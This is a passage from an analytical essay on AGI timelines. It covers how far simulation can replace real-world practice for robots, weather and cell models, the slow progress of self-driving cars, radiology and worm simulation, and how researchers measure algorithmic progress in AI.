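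RL makes a world model's serious errors more damaging, because the robot learns a clumsy grasp if the model predicts that the grasp will succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that world models often predict success when the robot would fail. It compared the success rates predicted by a standard world model with the actual rates. Its fitted line implies that a robot that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Its correction cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The actual rates in this experiment came from a conventional simulator, so errors on physical robots could be larger.

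One cause of the bias is that demonstrations mostly show people doing a task correctly, so they rarely show a failed grasp. *WorldSample* describes a world model trained on recordings of the robot's own practice, including failures and recoveries. It concludes that this variety helped the model predict situations the demonstrations had not covered.

Developers can also limit errors by restarting the simulation from real observations. If they restart a 100-step simulation every ten steps, the chance of an error somewhere is still 63%, but an error can spoil no more than ten steps. In *WoVR+*, each simulated attempt began with the opening camera images of a real one. *WoVR+* compared six combinations of task and control network, with 120 real and 120 simulated attempts for each, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the real and simulated success rates. A simulator this accurate could make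 many real tests unnecessary, at least for comparing versions of a robot on familiar tasks.

Correcting a world model can improve a robot's success rate more than the uncorrected model does. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a world model on 80 recordings of a real two-armed robot. Practice in this model raised average success on four tasks by 8 points, or by 20 points once the model's predictions had been aligned with the robot's physical behaviour. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two world models under the same training budget. The one that followed the robot's movements more faithfully produced final success rates 12 to 24 points higher on four real tasks. Each rate came from 25 trials, so these gaps amount to three to six extra successes per task.

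### Weather forecasts and models of cells

Weather forecasting is probably the most successful use of learned simulators outside games. AI weather models learn from decades of observations how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, while conventional forecasts solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global records. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to go another six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Errors grow over these steps, but each new forecast starts from fresh measurements.

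AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's latest hurricane model predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. This success relied on real-world measurements as well as simulation. The historical records used to train such models combine data from satellites, ships and weather stations with a physics-based model that fills in the gaps, so the AI models also benefit from decades of conventional science.

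Models of cells have been much less successful. Biologists want to predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when they switch one gene off or make it more active. Testing every gene in every kind of cell would take a vast number of experiments, and a reliable "virtual cell" could replace many of them.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, including five that other researchers had pretrained on large collections of cell data. One test used experiments that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers compared them with a simple sum:

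predicted activity = A + B − C

A and B are the activity levels measured after changing each gene alone, and C is the level in untreated cells. Every deep learning model made larger errors than this sum did, even though the sum leaves out any interaction between the two genes.

In other tests, the models predicted the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear formula, or even the average of all the results in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear formula that also used results from gene-changing experiments in another cell line. Pretraining on data from undisturbed cells helped only slightly. The main shortage therefore seems to be data from interventions, because even millions of records of undisturbed cells do not show the effects of changing a gene. All four datasets in the study came from cancer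 cells, so the results might differ for healthy ones.

Later results are mixed. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. Simple formulas were still highly competitive at predicting the effects of combined changes, and no method consistently made good predictions for new types of cell. However, one model, PerturbNet, was clearly better than the others at identifying which genes would change. Li and colleagues also show why weak models can look impressive. In most datasets, predicted and measured gene activity had a correlation above 0.95, but most genes barely change, so a model can score this well just by reproducing the cell's normal state.

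In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a basic linear method beat every deep learning model tested on a widely used dataset. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a newer model that came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 once the researchers included simple baselines. It did best with familiar cells, where its predicted changes for new combinations of gene and cell line had a correlation of 0.40 with the real ones, compared with 0.23 for copying the effects measured in other cell lines. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as unsettled because deep learning does better on some newer measures.

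Annual contests run by the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, also suggest that, for now, better predictions about cells require more experiments. More than 300 teams submitted final entries in 2025. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet beat naive baselines consistently on every measure, and that the winners combined deep learning with classical statistics. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, in which entrants had to predict the effects of switching off genes in six cell lines after seeing only undisturbed cells from each. Illumina (2026), a maker of gene-sequencing equipment, won and attributed its success to its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of real measurements. The top seven teams all drew on real experiments, according to the headline of DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案*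 (2026). Such experiments may later make others unnecessary.

Weather models have two large advantages over cell models. Forecasters observe the same atmosphere every day and find out within days whether a prediction was right. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so researchers cannot compare the same cell before and after a change. Forecasters also only have to predict what the atmosphere will do by itself, whereas biologists want to know the effects of interventions that nobody has tried.

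Even an accurate virtual cell could not replace a clinical trial, because a patient's lungs depend on many kinds of cells interacting over months or years.

### How much real data simulation saves

Most robotics studies report a higher success rate from the same amount of real data. Few directly measure how much less data would achieve the old rate. *GlanceWAM* (2026) is an exception. Its robot model started from a network that had learned from internet videos how scenes change over time. In simulated kitchens, it succeeded 72.2% of the time after 50 demonstrations per task, better than rival models that had 300. On a real robot, also with 50 demonstrations per task, its success rate averaged 79.2%, compared with 69.6% for a model pretrained on a large amount of robot data.

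| Example | Real data used for the task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | None | All of it |
| Robot soccer | Measurements of a motor | All 912 days of practice, with 58% success instead of the 70% achieved in simulation |
| *Zero-HLM*, walking and handling objects | None | 100 simulated demonstrations did about as well as 100 real ones |
| EfficientZero, Atari games | About 2 hours per game | About 500-fold, compared with DQN |
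| *GlanceWAM*, simulated kitchens | 50 demonstrations per task | At least sixfold, compared with rival models |
| Models of cells | Many gene-changing experiments | No consistent gain over simple formulas |

The EfficientZero and *GlanceWAM* figures probably overstate simulation's contribution, because the systems also differed from their rivals in other ways. Still, it seems fairly clear that simulation can replace nearly all real practice when people can write down the rules or measure the few properties that matter. If a simulator has to learn from recordings, how much real practice it can replace depends on whether the recordings cover the situations the AI will meet, including failures, and on whether developers can keep checking the simulator against reality. Without a reliable way to score success, extra practice may only teach the AI to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

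None of these measurements comes from work such as negotiating or managing a team, where a good simulator would help AGI most. If simulation also cut the real-world practice needed for such work by a factor of six, an AI that would otherwise need 14 months of continuous practice to master a job would need about ten weeks, which is within the three months of preparation allowed in the test for a top-expert-dominating AI.

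## How three cases of slow progress turned out

Developers of self-driving cars have combined real practice with simulation for more than a decade, so their record shows how long the delays described so far can last in one job. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited slow progress in driving, radiology and the simulation of a tiny worm as evidence that AGI was far off. They argued that all three should be much easier than AGI, yet AI developers had worked on them for years without success. They concluded that something fundamental was missing from AI's algorithms. (They also mentioned robot walking, which simulation has since improved a great deal.) Driving and radiology have advanced considerably since then, but the worm simulation has advanced much less.

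### Failed forecasts about self-driving cars

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive, the oldest from 1940. They judged that 27 had already proved too optimistic.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | The book *Magic Motorways* | 1960 |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer | 1985 |
| 2012 | A founder of Google | 2017 |
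| 2015 | Tesla's chief executive | 2017 |
| 2016 | Ford's chief executive | 2021 |
| 2022 | Tesla's chief executive | 2022 |

The grades assume that each forecaster meant cars that were widespread or on sale. Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a small driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so a Waymo director's 2014 forecast of 2017–2020 was correct on a looser reading. In 2010 the US transportation secretary named 2025, which was still in the future when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. That forecast also looks reasonable now, because Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

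### Slow feedback and rare situations

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blame much of the delay in self-driving cars on how slow and expensive it is to get feedback. AlphaZero could practise chess quickly and cheaply, but a car company has to run a fleet for years, and it learns little from most of the miles because nothing unusual happens. Each situation that causes trouble is rare, but there are many different kinds.

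Rare events also make safety slow to prove. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a self-driving car would have to go. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

P = e^(−rn)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that was as safe as they were would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A developer that wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers must therefore drive them at least that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

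More cars would shorten the wait, but regulators are unlikely to allow thousands of driverless cars without evidence that they are safe. One bad crash can also end a programme. In October 2023, a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service 14 months later.

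### What simulated miles added

Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its cars had covered about 270 million driverless miles on real roads by the end of June 2026. Simulation is most useful for dangerous events that a car rarely encounters, such as another vehicle cutting across three lanes of a freeway.

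Waymo found that replaying recorded drives was not enough. In a replay, the surrounding traffic does what it did originally, even if the self-driving car now brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles react, so the car can try different responses and learn from the consequences through reinforcement learning. A separate AI, called the Critic, looks for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, both in simulation and on the road.

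These simulated miles supplemented the real ones but did not replace them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a simulator needs a good model of reality, which is a large part of what a self-driving car has to learn. Developers may also not think of every situation they need to simulate.

Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's cars correctly treated the dead lights as four-way stops, but some sent requests to remote staff for confirmation before going on. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood at the dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. A simulation of one car at one junction would probably have missed the problem, because it came from many cars requesting help at once.

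### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to support a general claim about AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan states the claim in slides based on the essay as "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." On this view, AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing.

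Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks the process into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each step depends on the earlier ones, but the early steps also need feedback from the later ones, so a company that cannot yet deploy its product struggles to improve it.

Transformer reports that sceptics contrast AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through repeated practice, but self-driving cars took decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits slowed each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. According to Prospect, they note that hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use.

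The argument is strongest for work in which an early version of the AI could kill someone. A self-driving car with a human safety driver saves no wages, and the driver may have only a second to correct a mistake. By contrast, a lawyer can check an AI's draft contract before it does any harm, so the AI can be useful and gather feedback while it still makes many errors.

Slow feedback also explains only part of the delay in self-driving cars. In 2009, three years before neural networks transformed image recognition, Google began the project that became Waymo. Besides driving more miles, it had to wait for better algorithms, sensors and chips, which a developer starting today would already have.

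### Driverless cars in 2026

InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten markets in spring 2026, up from 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo (2026) said in February that it was on track to exceed a million a week by the end of the year. By late October it operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next, according to Hong. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported 250,000 driverless rides in a week in October 2025.

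*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses more detailed figures from California's regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above its previous peak in April. Growth had stalled over the summer, after the company stopped using freeways for more than two months.

Waymo took 11 years to launch its first public service, but between February and October 2026 it expanded from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities. Most of what its system learned in one city seems to carry over to the next. Each new city still needs some local work, such as detailed mapping, and getting permission can take longer than getting the system to drive there. Waymo is already preparing a service in Toronto but does not aim to carry riders there until 2028.

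Waymo's cars also crash much less often than people do. Over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, Waymo counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than it would expect from human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo made the comparison itself and chose where its cars drive, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain it. California's figures, which count any contact, however minor, show 6.0 collisions per million miles from July to September, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

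The service still depends on remote staff, who helped a car about four times per 100 rides in California, or about once every 200 miles. Cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. But investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, compared with the $30 billion that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took as a sign of pessimism.

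In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered it "not obvious" that AI drivers would match people in both quality and cost by 2043. Waymo's cars are already safer than human drivers in the places they serve, but the company has yet to show that it can match their cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also saw no effect on taxi jobs. By August 2026, a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta was complaining that Waymo had pushed down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

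### Seventeen years against 20 hours

A teenager needs roughly 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, or 500 miles at 25 miles an hour. By early 2020, the year it opened its driverless service, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, 40,000 times as many. It had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation.

The comparison leaves out both what the teenager already knows about the world and the fact that new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. Twenty hours of practice produces a much worse driver than Waymo needed. But even a person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers only 600,000 miles, a thirtieth of Waymo's total in 2020.

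The amount of data does not explain why Waymo took 11 years, however. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day could cover 20 million miles in 100 days. Waymo took longer because it had to invent its methods as it went and could add cars only as the cars became safer. An AI that needed just as much practice could learn much sooner in a job where the methods already existed and developers could safely run thousands of copies from the start.

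### Radiologists and the breast-screening trial

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found in 2023 that US regulators had approved about 200 AI tools for radiology, yet job advertisements were rising and the world was short of radiologists. Mousa (2025) reported in *Works in Progress* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

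This was partly because early tools performed worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. In some studies, scans of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, which made the test too easy. Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for such a tool, described more obstacles for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' essay. Radiologists can recognise a rare condition after seeing a single example. They also spend much of their time discussing findings with other doctors, and every hospital has its own procedures and restricts access to its data.

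Narayanan draws a different lesson. According to the slides, radiology should keep growing for decades, but apparently not because radiologists have any identified ability that AI lacks. Hinton may therefore have been roughly right about AI's ability to read images but wrong about the jobs. Radiologists do more than read images, and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

The best evidence on ability comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned women attending routine breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk and medium-risk scans and two read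 the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

To know how many cancers the radiologists had missed, the researchers had to wait for those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. They could then calculate the share found at screening:

share found = found at screening / (found at screening + diagnosed between screenings)

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
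| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. There were 11 fewer cancers between screenings with AI, which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can usually replace two without it. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test AI alone.

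The first woman joined in April 2021 and the last in December 2022. The researchers followed each woman for two years and published the final results in January 2026, 57 months after the start. By then, the AI they had tested was almost five years old. More clinics could have shortened the 20 months of enrolment, and faster analysis could have shortened the last 13 months, but neither could have shortened the two years of follow-up. Trials like this one delay the use of a medical AI much more than they delay the development of its abilities.

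### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its neural connections in 1986. A volunteer project called OpenWorm set out to simulate the whole animal, and enthusiasts predicted success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that simulated worms still could not crawl or eat.

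A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It does not show how strong each connection is, or whether a signal makes the next neuron more or less active. Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no direct connection with.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues measured some of the missing information. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because some signals travel outside the mapped connections. As with the models of cells discussed earlier, modeling the worm required data from interventions, and collecting it required new laboratory tools.

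Simulations have improved since then. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) connected 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards food like a real worm. But they had to adjust the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings, and they reproduced only one kind of behaviour. By the end of 2025, nobody had published a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

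The worm is the weakest of the three cases as evidence about AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly concede this when they say they do not expect AGI to come from simulating brains. Few companies have a reason to pay for a simulated worm, and AI has learned to prove famous conjectures in mathematics without one. Still, the worm case shows that having a complete map of a system can make researchers far too confident that they will soon understand it.

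### What each side can infer about AGI

Sceptics can point out that experts repeatedly mistook a good demonstration for a nearly finished product. Self-driving cars completed a mock city course in a 2007 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, 13 years before Waymo's public service opened. AI that does an office task correctly nine times out of ten may likewise be years from doing it reliably enough to work alone.

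They can also point to the cost of self-driving, on which the industry had spent about $100 billion by 2023. If each of the 923 occupations in Mercor's list required as much, the total would be $92 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Most jobs need no fleet of cars and would cost far less to learn, but the total shows why developers cannot automate the economy by repeating Waymo's approach one job at a time.

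Those who expect AGI soon can reply that the delays ended without the fundamental breakthrough that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought necessary. Waymo improved its cars with more data, better simulation and larger neural networks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in a footnote that commercial success for self-driving cars within the decade would not surprise them. But their main argument treated driving as far easier than anything close to AGI, because even rats and goldfish can learn a rudimentary version of it. AI has since solved mathematical problems that the best human experts could not solve, while self-driving cars still need remote help. So how easily animals or people learn a task is a poor guide to when AI will master it.

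The two sides still disagree about whether progress on systems built for one task is a good guide to progress on general ones. Waymo's early engineers wrote separate programs to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and little of that work would have helped a radiologist. A general model applies knowledge from other subjects to each new job. Waymo now uses models trained on both images and text to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic after a collision. If general knowledge is enough to handle many of the rare situations that once took years of driving to learn, AI should learn later jobs much faster than it learned to drive. Sceptics expect each job to have rare situations of its own, which AI will discover only by doing the work.

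## Whether new learning algorithms are needed, and how fast they arrive

Waymo's engineers made their cars safe without a fundamental breakthrough, but they were teaching a system only one job. Many researchers think an AI that can take up almost any job will need learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

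The question was only about scaling, so the result doesn't show when researchers expect someone to find the missing algorithm. A researcher who expected that to take a year could have given the same answer as one who expected it to take 50.

### What current methods may lack

One ability that may require a new algorithm is continual learning, which means continuing to improve while in use. A deployed model normally loses what it has learned from a text once that text leaves its context window. Developers can train the model further, but new training can overwrite old skills. For example, training one small model in a simulated shop made it much worse at household chores.

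Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason superintelligent AI might still not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which continual learning remains unsolved and skills never transfer well. AI would then excel at whatever developers turned into a benchmark or a training environment, and disappoint elsewhere. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some broader generalisation.

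Others emphasise human-like sample efficiency. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this definition, a model that masters a task after millions of attempts has shown skill but not much intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a less impressive career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

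Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models. The systems he favours predict an abstract description of what will happen next rather than every pixel of a video, most of which is irrelevant detail.

Another worry is that models may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. In 2023 Sutskever said that if language models turned out to have little economic value, the most likely reason would be unreliability, since people would still have to check all their answers. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models still can't check their own work well enough. A model may write far more code than a person but not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the researcher must make up for its weaknesses.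 Schulman described a repeating cycle in which users hail a new model as AGI, then begin to notice its mistakes about a month later.

### Tests of adaptation in 2026

Chollet's tests offer the clearest recent evidence about learning from little data. Each puzzle in the earlier versions gives a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal.

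According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the best entry in the new ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to the puzzle it is solving.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software that manages what a model sees and remembers, and the standard one lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI, so the extra 37 points came from the software. Some apparent gaps in learning ability may therefore need better engineering rather than a new algorithm, although an AI that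 needs special software for one kind of test is less general than one that doesn't.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of current methods, quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of levels. He is impressed that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each new world, including the lengths of its mechanisms and what each control did. But he thinks the key unanswered question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended real work.

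These results weaken the claim that current methods cannot learn new rules from little experience. They are weaker evidence about continual learning, because each world is small, whereas an employee has to build up knowledge over months. They also don't test LeCun's claim about the physical world, where objects are hard to recognise and actions have uncertain results.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

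Even if current algorithms lack something that artificial general intelligence needs, steady improvement might soon supply it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual measure of this improvement, which is how much less computing power developers need to reach the same capability. If last year's methods needed 600 units of training compute and this year's need 100, algorithms have become six times as efficient.

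Comparing models over several years is difficult because benchmarks soon become too easy. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could compare two models that had no benchmark in common.

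They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra computing power and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods and data within each family, so the larger models were better only because they had more computing power. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

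The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50. One Llama family alone gives 4 and another gives 20. A smaller k means computing power explains less of the improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to algorithms.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power later developers needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. One commenter objects that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, which makes the efficiency gains of later models look huge.

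Jared Kaplan, who has access to a leading developer's records as Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

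Kaplan's claim is consistent with the sixfold estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, a sixfold improvement in algorithms would then account for 56% of the combined growth in compute and algorithms, and a threefold improvement for only 44%.

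How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the measure. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same error at predicting text after pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because of reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, without capabilities accelerating as much.

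### Better data or better algorithms

Some of the measured progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, such as an old recipe with new data. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

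The data improved because later collections drew on far more of the web and used better filters. One 2025 collection used a program trained to pick out the text that helps models most. Filtering selects good text that people have already written, so it cannot keep improving the data indefinitely without new or AI-generated text.

Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from messy text as well. Their measure also undervalues some algorithms, because many improvements to model design kept large training runs from failing or becoming too slow, and a test on small models cannot detect that benefit.

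This distinction matters for forecasting new learning algorithms because a better data filter may make a model cheaper without bringing it any closer to learning on the job. But automated researchers could speed up data work too, since they can train many small models on different data and see which do best.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Other improvements depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues reversed innovations one at a time in small models and measured how much more computing power the models needed. Most innovations saved less than half of the computing power. Together, the tested innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and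 2023.

Much of the discrepancy disappears if some algorithms become more valuable as computing power grows. Before the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, many developers used LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. At a modest level of accuracy, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM. At a higher level, it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the computing budgets of 2023:

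| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other innovations counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 relies on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and most work on data. Still, its small-model results come from direct experiments, whereas the earlier study inferred progress from published models. That study concluded that changes in the benefit of scale were negligible, but such changes are hard to detect in historical data because algorithms improved as computing budgets grew.

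*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until developers have more computing power. Automated researchers could then invent algorithms that their company could not yet use. The paper also suggests a less discouraging explanation for the evidence, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were planning larger training runs, and might have found different ones if computing power had stayed fixed.

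Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the effect but expects it to be small in companies' own figures. In Davidson's invented example, a 2026 model uses three times as much computing power as a 2025 model. The new methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the larger scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the original scale. The correction is modest because computing power grows for only a year, compared with more than a decade in the historical studies. This is a good answer if companies compare their methods often, but Davidson is guessing that they do and asks them to publish the data.

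### Why a steady trend does not date a breakthrough

The estimates below differ in what they measure, but all of them turn uneven progress into an average annual rate.

| Source | Period and subject | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, small models, data and recipes combined | 1.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, extrapolated to the largest budgets | 2.1 times |
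| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, published language models | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on 38 benchmarks | About 6 times, range 1 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 2023–2025, matching existing capabilities | 16 to 60 times |

If one new design accounts for 72% of the gains over 11 years, the average annual rate is a poor guide to when the next such design will appear. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a modern Transformer that doubles its efficiency by activating only part of its network for each word. As computing power grows, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows rapid progress even though nobody has invented anything new.

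Breakthroughs can also make progress faster than the trend predicts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index of the best models' capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Ho and colleagues show that a forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress.

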